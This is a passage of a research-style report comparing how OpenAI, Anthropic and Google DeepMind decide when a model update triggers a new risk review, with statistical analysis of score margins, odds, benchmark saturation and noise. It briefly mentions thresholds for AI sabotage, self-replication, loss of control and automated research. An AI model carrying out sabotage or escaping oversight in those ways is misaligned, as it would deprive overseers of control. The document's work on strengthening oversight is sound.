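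OpenAI then runs scalable evaluations, which are automated tests, on covered models. For each one, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a performance level that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous capability. The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold and recommend safeguards, conclude that it hasn't and recommend nothing further, or ask for a "deep dive". Deep dives include attacks on the model by human experts, outside evaluations and laboratory studies.

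An indicative threshold is based on the level of a score, not on how much the score has changed. Crossing it isn't decisive, because the group also weighs other evidence, such as how sound the tests were. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's SB 53 and the EU code, uses the same method. It sets performance levels in advance that indicate whether a model may have entered a new risk tier. OpenAI, too, thinks some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but cannot establish that a model has it. It has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. The framework has tiers for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, but none yet for harmful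 manipulation.

The legal framework counts an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the older Preparedness Framework is concerned with thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the descriptions of the legal framework's upper two tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons closely match the Preparedness Framework's "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds, so the broader definition of harm does not appear to have made deeper review start any earlier.

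OpenAI doesn't give the performance levels in the Preparedness Framework or in the risk assessment rules of the Frontier Governance Framework. Choosing them in advance should still help, because a high score is harder to explain away once the company has committed to a level. Outsiders can't tell from these documents whether the company chose sensible levels or kept to them.

### The trouble with publishing a fixed level

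Anthropic's first policy did publish a threshold for early signs that a model could replicate itself, which was a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks. *Responsible Scaling*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that in practice the model had to pass at least half the tasks, and that it passed a task if it succeeded in at least one attempt in ten.

The scoring rule makes a large difference, so a published percentage is not very informative unless readers also know what counts as a pass. If one success in ten attempts is enough to pass a task, a model that succeeds once at each of five tasks and never at five others meets the 50% threshold, even though only 5% of its attempts succeeded.

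IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* also argues that such a threshold is hard to translate into a risk to society. It argues instead for thresholds based on absolute risk above a baseline, for example a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have been possible without AI. This is an absolute margin on the probability of disaster rather than on a test score. It is closer to what people care about, but nobody can measure a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe with a benchmark, so a developer would still need a score to decide when to start the analysis.

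In version 2 of its policy, Anthropic replaced prespecified evaluations with a general argument that each model was far enough from the dangerous level. Its reasons were that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. These are real problems, but under this approach the company decides what counts as enough evidence after it has seen the results.

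### Anthropic's "significantly more capable"

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some that only its staff use. A new release doesn't automatically lead to a new report.

Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of a model's risks in two situations:

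- It publicly releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment (sabotage by an AI system, for instance) and automated research.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks of misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of all the models it has publicly analysed for such risks. It then has 30 days to publish.

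Both tests require judgement, as the policy doesn't define "significantly" or "significantly exceed" with a number. The test for a public release compares capability, while the test for an internal model compares risk. Risk could increase without any rise in score if Anthropic gave the model more freedom or access to more sensitive systems.

The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, not when its staff start using the model, so a slow internal discussion would delay publication without breaking the rule. A publicly released model that falls just short of "significantly more capable" still appears in the next Risk Report, which comes out every three to six months.

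The fourfold margin in version 2.2 determined whether Anthropic had to run comprehensive tests, whereas the judgement in version 3.4 determines whether it has to publish an analysis before the next report. Anthropic commits to describing the capability and alignment evaluations of every model that a Risk Report covers, though it may analyse similar models together if it can justify the grouping.

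Outside checks on the judgement are limited. About once a year a third party reviews whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures in its policy, but the review excludes substantive outcomes, so the reviewer might confirm that someone made a determination without checking whether it was right. Anthropic argues that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers need to provide a risk analysis and whether that analysis is adequate. It also acknowledges that companies may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment.

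In February 2026, for example, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross Version 2.2's threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities, so it published one for Opus 4.6.

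Here, a comparison with an earlier model led to extra scrutiny even though Anthropic thought the new model was still below the fixed level. This seems a good use of a change trigger, since a fixed level offers little protection if nobody can tell whether a model has reached it. The announcement doesn't give a score margin for "clearly exceeding", so it sets no precedent for how large a rise Anthropic could have ignored.

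### Alert thresholds and buffers

Google DeepMind has a rule on a "material increase in performance" but does not quantify it. It also sets alert thresholds below the capability level that would require stronger safeguards.

An alert threshold only works if it is far enough below the dangerous level. Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 50% and the alert threshold is 45%. If scores can rise by 8 points between tests, a model could go from 44% to 52% and cross both at once. The gap has to be at least as large as the biggest rise likely between two tests, so a developer that tests less often needs a lower alert threshold.

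Anthropic's first policy had a comparable safeguard, a sixfold buffer in compute between current models and the dangerous level. With tests at every fourfold rise in compute, this leaves a further factor of 1.5 for mistakes. Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not predict one with confidence using its techniques. It relied on observation and rough forecasts instead, then dropped the requirement in version 2.

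Version 2 also turned an earlier threshold into something close to an alert. Under the first policy, signs that a model could survive and copy itself without human help would automatically have triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic then decided that the abilities it first had in mind would not justify the stricter standard, so from October 2024 reaching this "checkpoint" led to more evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards. It set the checkpoint at the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

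### One update under several rules

Suppose a developer fully assessed a model two months ago and has since added reasoning training without a new pre-training run. The model's score on a cyberattack benchmark has risen from 10% to 30%. The indicative threshold is 50%, a figure chosen for this example.

| Rule | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling of effective compute (OpenAI, 2023) | relative, on an input | does not fire if only pre-training counts |
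| Fourfold rise in effective compute (Anthropic, version 2.2) | relative, on performance measured as compute | probably does not fire, because Anthropic planned to measure it in pre-training |
| Six months of improvements (Anthropic, version 2.2) | absolute, on time | does not fire for another four months |
| Indicative threshold (OpenAI, version 2) | level threshold | does not fire |
| "Unexpectedly significant" increase (OpenAI, version 2) | judgement | fires if OpenAI had forecast a much smaller rise |
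| "Significantly more capable" (Anthropic, version 3.4) | judgement | fires if Anthropic considers the rise significant |
| "Material increase in performance" (Google DeepMind) | judgement | probably fires |

Although the score has tripled, none of the numerical rules triggers a review. Only the rules that depend on judgement are likely to do so. This is one invented case, and the result would be nearly the opposite for a model with five times the compute and no better score. But updates that rely on reasoning training are now common, and a numerical margin on the score itself would have triggered a review here, whether set at 5 percentage points or at 20% of the baseline.

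### Triggers based on the rate of progress

OpenAI and Anthropic also have thresholds for how fast AI as a whole is improving. They are concerned that if AI systems take over AI research, new capabilities might appear faster than anyone could assess them. A rule based on the gap between two models would not trigger a review if each new model were only slightly better than the last, even if new models arrived much sooner.

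Under version 3.4, one way for Anthropic to reach its threshold for automated research is to observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. The new rate must be double both the rate that Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, is a substantial cause of the doubling, and that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration.

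Doubling the rate of progress squares the year's gain rather than doubling it, because two years' progress happens in one. In Anthropic's example, compute triples in a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which multiplies effective compute by 9. At double that rate, effective compute is multiplied by 9 × 9, or 81, in a year. In general, if normal progress multiplies effective compute by g each year, progress at k times the normal rate multiplies it by g^k. The table uses Anthropic's baseline of 9.

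| Effective scale-up in one year | Rate compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| 9 times | 1 |
| 18 times | 1.3 |
| 27 times | 1.5 |
| 81 times | 2 |
| 59,049 times | 5 |

Someone who read "double" as 18 times would trigger review when progress was only about 30% faster than usual. Anthropic's earlier wording was also ambiguous about whether the rate of progress or researchers' productivity had to double. These differ because researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily produce twice the progress. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of progress.

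The baseline has changed too. Version 2.2 used average progress from early 2018 to early 2024, which Anthropic estimated at about 35-fold a year. Two years at that rate is 35 squared, or 1,225-fold, which the company rounded to about 1,000. The rule therefore had a definite number, although it rested partly on the informal estimate for improvements after pre-training. Version 3.4 has no fixed figure, and the 9 and 81 are only an illustration.

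Version 3.4 also made clear that the threshold is not crossed when AI speeds up research but overall progress does not accelerate. Suppose progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at a factor of 9. Since 9 is 3 squared, AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what would otherwise have happened. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the trend might continue at its present speed. This fits its aim of detecting runaway acceleration, but it means that AI could account for half of all progress, by this measure, without crossing the threshold.

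OpenAI's rule requires a much larger acceleration. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a research agent better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, made in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), at a pace that can be sustained for several months.

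If each model generation represents the same multiple of effective compute, progress at five times the speed corresponds to the last row of the table. The comparison with Anthropic is rough because the two companies use different baselines. Even so, progress could be four times as fast as in 2024 without meeting OpenAI's lagging indicator.

The obvious objection is that this would trigger review too late. At one generation every four weeks, three new generations would arrive during the 12 weeks spent waiting to see whether the pace lasts. At the 2024 pace, they would have taken 60 weeks. Critics had worried from the start that thresholds would trigger too late, and *OpenAI preparedness framework* expressed hope that OpenAI would lower the ones in its 2023 draft. OpenAI must halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so a late trigger would postpone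 the halt until the systems were already far more capable.

OpenAI partly addresses this with a leading indicator that could be met sooner and an earlier "High" level, for a model whose effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. At that level OpenAI requires stronger security and expects to have made significant progress on its other preparations. Anthropic's threshold can also be met earlier, because it counts expected as well as observed acceleration. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but version 3.4 doesn't set any.

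## How do the two margins behave when the baseline score is low or high?

An absolute margin lets a low score grow to several times its baseline before review is required. A relative margin lets a high score rise by many percentage points, and when the baseline is near the top of the scale, neither margin can trigger review. For illustration, the calculations below use an absolute margin (a) of 5 percentage points and a relative margin (r) of 20%.

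### Where the margins cross and where they stop working

| Baseline score | 5-point margin fires above | 20% margin fires above | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 2.4% | relative |
| 15% | 20% | 18% | relative |
| 25% | 30% | 30% | same |
| 50% | 55% | 60% | absolute |
| 80% | 85% | 96% | absolute |
| 90% | 95% | cannot fire | absolute |
| 96% | cannot fire | cannot fire | neither |

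The absolute margin a and the relative margin r require the same rise when the baseline p0 equals a/r, which here is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The relative margin is stricter below that baseline, where a fifth of the score is less than 5 points, and the absolute margin is stricter above it.

The crossing point depends on the size of both margins. With an absolute margin of 2 points and a relative margin of 50%, it falls to a baseline of 4%. With margins of 20 points and 20%, it is 100%, so the relative margin is stricter at every lower baseline. Calling one kind of margin stricter therefore makes little sense without giving the size of both margins and the baseline.

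Each margin also has a baseline at and above which it can't trigger review, because no score can exceed 100%. For the relative margin, this is the baseline at which p0 × (1 + r) reaches 100%, which is 1/(1 + r), or about 83%. For the absolute margin, it is 1 − a, or 95%, because from there even a perfect score is a rise of at most 5 points, and the rule requires more than 5. A larger relative margin lowers this limit. For example, a rule that requires a score to more than double can't trigger review from any baseline of 50% or higher.

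Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with relative risks. Huitfeldt (2022) points out in *Mindel C. Sheps* that multiplying a probability by a fixed ratio can give a result above 1. A doctor would easily recognize such a prediction as wrong. If an AI developer uses a 20% relative margin and the baseline score is 90%, the threshold for review is 108%, so no later model can trigger a review on that benchmark while the baseline stays at 90%.

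### A baseline of zero

Relative change divides by the baseline, so it is undefined when the baseline is zero. But if the rule uses multiplication and triggers review when p1 is greater than p0 × (1 + r), a baseline of zero gives a threshold of zero, so any success triggers review. The two versions agree at every other baseline. A developer whose model has just solved its first hazardous task would need a full assessment under the multiplication version, but could argue under the division version that the rule doesn't apply.

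When the baseline score is just above zero, the relative margin fires very easily. On a test with 100 tasks, if the baseline model solved between one and four, a single extra success is enough to fire it, and one extra success can easily be luck. If the baseline model solved five, a sixth success is a rise of exactly 20%, so the margin fires only at seven successes in total. When the baseline is zero, the absolute margin works normally and fires at the sixth success.

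### Four rises in score

The table applies both margins to four pairs of scores.

| Scores | Absolute change | Relative change | Odds ratio | Change in failure rate | Which rule fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | +2 points | +200% | 3.06 | −2% | relative |
| 40% to 46% | +6 points | +15% | 1.28 | −10% | absolute |
| 90% to 96% | +6 points | +6.7% | 2.67 | −60% | absolute |
| 96% to 99% | +3 points | +3.1% | 4.13 | −75% | neither |

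The rise from 96% to 99% has the largest odds ratio of the four but exceeds neither margin, so it would not trigger review even under a rule that requires exceeding only one of them.

This matters when a task has many steps. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, each succeeds independently with the probability in the table, and one failure ends the attempt. At 96% per step, the whole attack succeeds 44% of the time (0.96 to the 20th power), and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Real attackers can often recover from a failed step, so the difference is probably smaller in practice. But reducing failures from 4 in 100 to 1 in 100 can still determine whether a model completes long tasks without help.

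A small change near the top may also mean much less. If both models already know everything the test covers, the last few points could come from better answer formatting. The scores alone don't distinguish these cases, which is a reason to review small gains near the top, but neither margin would require it.

### Successes or failures

The order of the four pairs reverses when relative change is measured in failures instead of successes. The rise from 1% to 3% is by far the largest relative change in successes but the smallest in failures, and the opposite is true of the rise from 96% to 99%. A rule that required review whenever failures fell by more than 20% would trigger review for only the bottom two rows of the table.

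Absolute changes and odds ratios avoid this problem. On a log scale, switching from successes to failures only changes the sign of the odds ratio:

- log odds ratio for successes, 96% to 99%: ln(99/24) = +1.42
- log odds ratio for failures, 4% to 1%: ln(24/99) = −1.42

The logarithm is useful because raw odds ratios are lopsided. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) notes that their range depends on the direction of the effect, with falls limited to values between 0 and 1 and rises able to take any value above 1.

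Such reversals also occur in medical research. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) gives an example in which a relative risk leads to opposite conclusions about who is more affected, depending on which of two opposite outcomes the researcher counts. In AI research, *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) estimates that 78.5% of a benchmark gap fails to appear in real data when the gap is measured in percentage points, 80.3% when it is measured in log-odds, and 60.0% when it is measured as the share of remaining errors removed.

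In 1958, Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, proposed counting the people who suffer an outcome when a treatment lowers its risk, and the people who escape it when a treatment raises its risk. If the outcome is success at a hazardous task, a better model raises its probability, so under her rule developers would count failures.

*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) explains why an effect can be the same proportion at any baseline. Penicillin causes a severe allergic reaction in some patients. If the share of susceptible people is the same everywhere, and susceptibility is independent of other causes of the reaction, the drug harms the same fraction of those who would otherwise have had no reaction, whatever the background risk. Similarly, a tool might let an AI model solve one in ten of the tasks it used to fail. A score of 1%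 would then rise to 10.9% and a score of 90% to 91%, with failures falling by 10% in both cases.

But Sheps wanted a measure that stays constant between groups of patients, so that doctors can apply a trial's results to people with different risks. A safety trigger instead needs a measure that follows the danger. With a 20% margin on failures, a model could go from solving no hazardous tasks to solving 20% of them without a review. That seems unacceptable for a capability that nobody has seen before, so counting failures could only supplement a rule based on successes.

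### The logistic model of test scores

A percentage point is hard to gain at the ends of the scale because most tasks there are either far too hard for the model or far too easy. The usual way to describe this is a logistic model, an S-shaped curve that relates a model's ability to its score:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here p is the score, C the model's ability, D the difficulty of the test and α the steepness of the curve. When ability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the curve explained 71% of the variation on average, which is good for a formula that describes each model with one number.

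Rearranging the formula gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D). The left side is the log-odds of success, which rises by the same amount for equal steps in ability. Each step changes the score by about α × p(1 − p) times the size of the step. If α is 1, a step of 0.1 adds 2.5 percentage points at a baseline of 50% but only about 0.2 at 2%.

The approximation is rough for larger steps, so it's better to use the full formula. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a score from 2% to about 5%, from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%. In this model, all three rises reflect the same improvement. Only the second rise exceeds the 5-point margin, while the first two exceed the 20% margin.

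The gap between two success rates depends on how difficult the tasks are. *CWE-bench* (2026), a security benchmark, uses a logistic model with one slope for all 250 tasks. In that model, the top group of AI agents, which includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, has a 77% chance of solving the task of median difficulty, and the lowest group has a 42% chance. The gap is 35 points, and the odds ratio is about 4.6. On a much harder task that the lowest group solves 2% of the time, the same odds ratio implies nearly 9% for the top group. The gap there is only about 7 points, but the ratio between the two success rates is more than 4, compared with 1.8 on the median task.

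The table shows how much ability a developer can add before each margin triggers review, calculated using the model. It gives this amount as the increase in log-odds from the baseline score to the trigger.

| Baseline score | Step allowed by the 5-point margin | Step allowed by the 20% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.84 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.35 | 1.79 |
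| 94% | 1.84 | no limit |

The absolute margin allows about nine times as much improvement from a baseline of 1% or 94% as from 50%. The relative margin allows a nearly constant amount of improvement at low baselines. When almost every attempt fails, the odds of success are close to the success rate, so a 20% rise in the rate is nearly a 20% rise in the odds. The relative margin is therefore a fairly good test of ability up to a baseline of about 25%, but at 80% it allows about ten times as much improvement as at 1%.

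### A margin in odds

If equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in ability, a rule could set its margin as an odds ratio, firing when the new odds exceed the old odds times some constant k. Setting k at 1.29 gives this rule the same threshold as the other two at a baseline of 25%. It then fires above 1.3% from a baseline of 1%, above 56% from 50%, and above about 92% from 90%. A large enough rise can trigger it from any baseline below 100%. It flags all four pairs in the earlier table except 40% to 46%, which falls just short of the threshold.

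People who analyse benchmark scores already convert them to log-odds, which spreads out the scores that bunch together near 0% and 100%. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which describes a tool for predicting missing scores, tests this conversion among others.

The same spreading makes an odds-ratio margin very sensitive at both ends of the scale. On a 100-task test, one more solved task is enough to trigger review from a baseline of either 1% or 96%. The odds ratio has no finite value if the baseline is zero or the new score is perfect.

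An odds ratio can't be calculated from a baseline of 0%, so analysts adjust the data. *ProactBench* (2026) adds half a success and half a failure to each count before calculating the odds. *GIM* (2026) rescales all scores to the range from 0.1% to 99.9%. For a rise from 0% to 3%, the first method gives an odds ratio of about 7 if the test has 100 tasks and about 63 if it has 1,000. The second gives about 32.

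*GIM* reports that making the squeeze ten times smaller or larger left its ranking of models almost unchanged. But the squeeze affects a trigger more than a ranking. For the rise from 0% to 3%, the odds ratio is about 310 with the smallest squeeze in that range and about 4 with the largest. A rule written in odds would have to specify the squeeze, because otherwise the developer could choose it after seeing the scores.

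There is also no natural value for k. *BRIDGE* (2026) points out that the units of ability in such models have no meaning until someone links them to something outside the test, and it uses the time people need for a task. An odds ratio of 1.29 corresponds to the same step at every baseline within a single benchmark, but the formula doesn't show whether that step is dangerous.

### When the logistic model fails

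**Mixed difficulty.** *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes the usual simplifying assumption that all questions in a set are equally hard. If they aren't, the score moves less than p(1 − p) suggests. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in half the set and a 10% chance in the other half, so its score is 50%. If all the questions were equally hard, a one-unit increase in log-odds would raise the score to 73%. Here, the same increase raises the easy half to 96% and the hard half to 23%, so the overall score rises to only about 60%.

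A smooth spread of difficulty does little harm, since Ho and colleagues' slope, α, can be smaller for benchmarks with a wide spread. Gaps in difficulty do more harm. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) arranged the questions of 25 popular benchmarks by difficulty and found that eight had an empty stretch covering at least a tenth of the range. In HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap covered 16.5% of the range. If a model improves only at tasks within such a gap, its score may not change however often the developer repeats the test, and a margin in points, percentages or odds cannot detect the improvement.

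Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that when a model in METR's data tried the same task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. This suggests that tasks differ greatly in difficulty for any one model. A score of 50% therefore tends to mean that a model reliably solves half the tasks, and how far the next improvement raises the score depends on how many of the remaining tasks are only slightly too hard for it.

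If 5% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 95%. A rise from 90% to 94% then removes four-fifths of the avoidable failures. The odds ratio for that rise is 1.74 across all questions, but 5.2 across the questions with correct keys. The blind zones, where no rise can reach the margin, also start at lower baselines, at 90% for the 5-point margin and about 79% for the 20% margin.

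Labeling errors are common enough to need checking. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used answers from 114 models to fit a curve with its own ceiling to each of about 19,000 questions. They looked for questions on which stronger models matched the answer key less often than weaker ones. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong labels, judged against reference labels that another AI model had compiled. A developer could use this method to remove mislabeled questions before setting a margin.

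On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses at random scores about 25%. If one model scores 26% and its successor 30%, neither margin triggers review. Subtracting the 25 points due to chance and dividing by the remaining 75 changes the scores to 1.3% and 6.7%, a fivefold rise. This correction helps with long tests, but it brings the baseline close to zero, where relative change is least stable.

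**Saturation.** No formula can recover a difference that the test didn't record. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) reports a simulation in which about a quarter of the examinees answered every question correctly. Their data were identical, so changing the scale could not separate them. The same happens at the bottom of the scale. Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. When scores get near either end, replacing the benchmark with a harder or easier one is better than adjusting the margin.

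### The case for an absolute margin

An absolute margin is easy to audit because an outsider can subtract one score from the other without knowing how the developer treats zeros or whether it counts successes or failures.

An absolute rise of 5 points means 5 more successes in every 100 attempts, whatever the baseline. If people make a fixed number of attempts and each success does the same damage, the extra damage is proportional to the absolute change. The rise from 40% to 46% would then add three times as much damage as the rise from 1% to 3%, because it adds 60 successes per 1,000 attempts instead of 20.

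Medical researchers reason the same way in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is acceptably close to the standard one. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* (Quartagno, Walker and colleagues, 2020) compares a rise in bad outcomes from 5% to 10% with one from 45% to 50%. Both add 50 bad outcomes per 1,000 patients, so an investigator who cares only about that number should treat them alike, but many would consider the first more serious.

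When the baseline is low, a result can meet an absolute margin despite a large relative increase. Azzolina, Bressan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Non-Inferiority Across Effect Scales*, describe the cancer trial TARGIT-A, which met its absolute margin of 2.5 points although the new treatment more than doubled the risk of recurrence. In another trial, ISAR-SAFE, bad outcomes were much rarer than expected. Quartagno and colleagues report that the results were well within the absolute margin but also consistent with a threefold increase in risk, so the investigators did not declare the treatment non-inferior. They had chosen the margin for a higher baseline risk. An AI developer would make the same mistake by keeping a 5-point margin when it moves to a harder benchmark, where the baseline score is lower.

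### The case for a relative margin

The main advantage of a relative margin is that it can catch a dangerous capability when it first appears. If a model solves 1% of hazardous tasks, its successor can solve 6% without triggering a review under the 5-point margin, while the 20% margin triggers a review once the successor solves 2 of 100 tasks.

Low success rates matter most when attackers can retry easily and can tell when they have succeeded. If attempts are independent, an attacker with 50 attempts has a 39% chance of at least one success when the success rate is 1%, and a 78% chance when it is 3%. If the model already succeeds 40% of the time, ten attempts will almost certainly produce at least one success, so a rise to 46% makes hardly any difference to an attacker who keeps trying.

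Relative change also tracks harm that multiplies as the success rate rises. If a monitoring team receives ten successful misuses a month, the most it can handle, and the success rate triples, it will receive 30, whether the rate was 1% or 20% before. The effect compounds when an attack needs several successes in a row. Tripling the chance of success at each of four steps makes the whole attack 81 times as likely to succeed, although a model that succeeds at only 3% of steps would still almost never complete it.

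This last example is also the best argument against relying on ratios, because an enormous multiple of a negligible risk can still be negligible. For severe harms at low baselines, though, the relative margin still seems better, because missing a first appearance is much worse than raising a false alarm.

Quartagno and colleagues describe OVIVA, a trial comparing tablets with intravenous antibiotics for bone and joint infections. The investigators expected treatment to fail in 5% of the control group and were willing to accept 10% with tablets. The actual failure rate was 12.5%. At that rate, a fixed difference would have allowed 17.5% with tablets, a fixed ratio 25%, and a fixed odds ratio about 23%. The investigators settled on 20%, which is between the fixed difference and the fixed ratio but matches none of the three measures.

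### Scales without a maximum

A ratio suits measures of capability with no upper limit, as it does training compute. The best-known such measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), using human time puts very different tasks on a common scale.

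*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates the horizon by fitting a logistic curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of task length. On that scale, multiplying the horizon by a given factor is the same size of step from any baseline. The paper's estimates run from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. An absolute margin of 5 minutes would have let GPT-2's successor improve 150-fold without a review, but would trigger a review of o3's successor after a rise of less than 5%.

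A ratio also depends less on the success rate the developer chooses. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task a model completes 50% of the time (its 50% horizon) is four to six times as long as its 80% horizon. Suppose a model's 50% horizon rises from 100 to 150 minutes and its 80% horizon from 20 to 30 minutes. Both have risen by half, but the first has gained 50 minutes and the second 10. In their data, the two horizons doubled at almost the same pace, every 207 and 204 days.

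Equal ratios still don't guarantee equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian re-examined METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises, and a ratio margin would trigger review too readily in the first range. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume that tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours will follow the same pattern, so a margin for more capable models would need to be rechecked as the tasks get longer.

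## How large must a margin be to stand clear of measurement noise?

On a test with 100 tasks, chance alone can raise a score by more than 5 points. If two equally capable models each solve half of such tasks on average, the second will beat the first by more than 5 points in about 22% of comparisons. A 20% relative margin produces fewer false alarms at that baseline, in about 10% of comparisons. But if both models solve only 2% of tasks on average, the relative margin triggers a false alarm about 40% of the time and the 5-point margin almost never does.

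A developer can reduce these false alarms by widening the margin or making the test more precise. Widening the margin is free, but it lets larger real changes through without review. Making the test more precise costs money, mostly for extra tasks and runs.

### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could have chosen. Each result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the model succeeds with probability p, the variance of one result is p(1 − p), and the average of n independent results has one nth of that variance. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in a score, is the square root:

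SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

With 100 tasks and a true rate of 50%, this is 5 percentage points. When two models take independent samples of n tasks each, their variances add:

SE of the difference = √[p0(1 − p0)/n + p1(1 − p1)/n]

For two models at 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 7.1 points. Roughly 95% of random differences between equal models fall within 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points.

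Only a rise triggers review, so with a margin of about 1.645 standard errors, two equally capable models would trigger it by chance 5% of the time. The table gives this margin in points and as a share of the baseline.

| True score of both models | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.3 points (163%) | 1.0 point (51%) |
| 10% | 7.0 points (70%) | 2.2 points (22%) |
| 50% | 11.6 points (23%) | 3.7 points (7%) |

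Noise in percentage points is greatest for scores near 50%, while noise as a share of the baseline is greatest for scores near zero. If the old model solved 2 tasks out of 100, one more success is a 50% relative rise, so any relative margin below 50% would trigger review as soon as the new model solved three.

These figures assume that the tasks are independent. Tests often contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A test with about a ninth as many independent questions would have the same standard error. A cyberattack benchmark that builds 100 tasks from 20 pieces of software could have the same problem.

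*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on similar questions in general. The error in the first is smaller because it excludes the luck of which tasks the benchmark's makers chose. A safety trigger needs the second, even if a developer only wants to know how its models perform on that benchmark, because the benchmark stands in for attacks that nobody has written down. The EU code's "negligible margin of error" could refer to the error in either.

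### How many tasks a test needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a real rise of a given size. For a one-sided test that lets equal models set off a false alarm 5% of the time, and detects the rise 80% of the time, each model needs about

n = 6.18 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

tasks, where 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.84)². The two numbers in the bracket come from the 5% and the 80%.

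| True rise | Absolute change | Relative change | Tasks per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 5 points | 10% | about 1,230 |
| 50% to 60% | 10 points | 20% | about 300 |
| 2% to 2.4% | 0.4 points | 20% | about 16,600 |
| 2% to 4% | 2 points | 100% | about 900 |
| 2% to 7% | 5 points | 250% | about 210 |

The third row is a serious problem for relative margins, which are most attractive at low baselines. Hardly any test of dangerous capabilities could have 16,600 tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that specialised tests tend to have tens or hundreds of questions because experts have to write or label them. One example it gives is a set of 510 labelled contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. At that price per item, 16,600 items would cost about $65 million. A rule that looks for a doubling from 2% is much more realistic.

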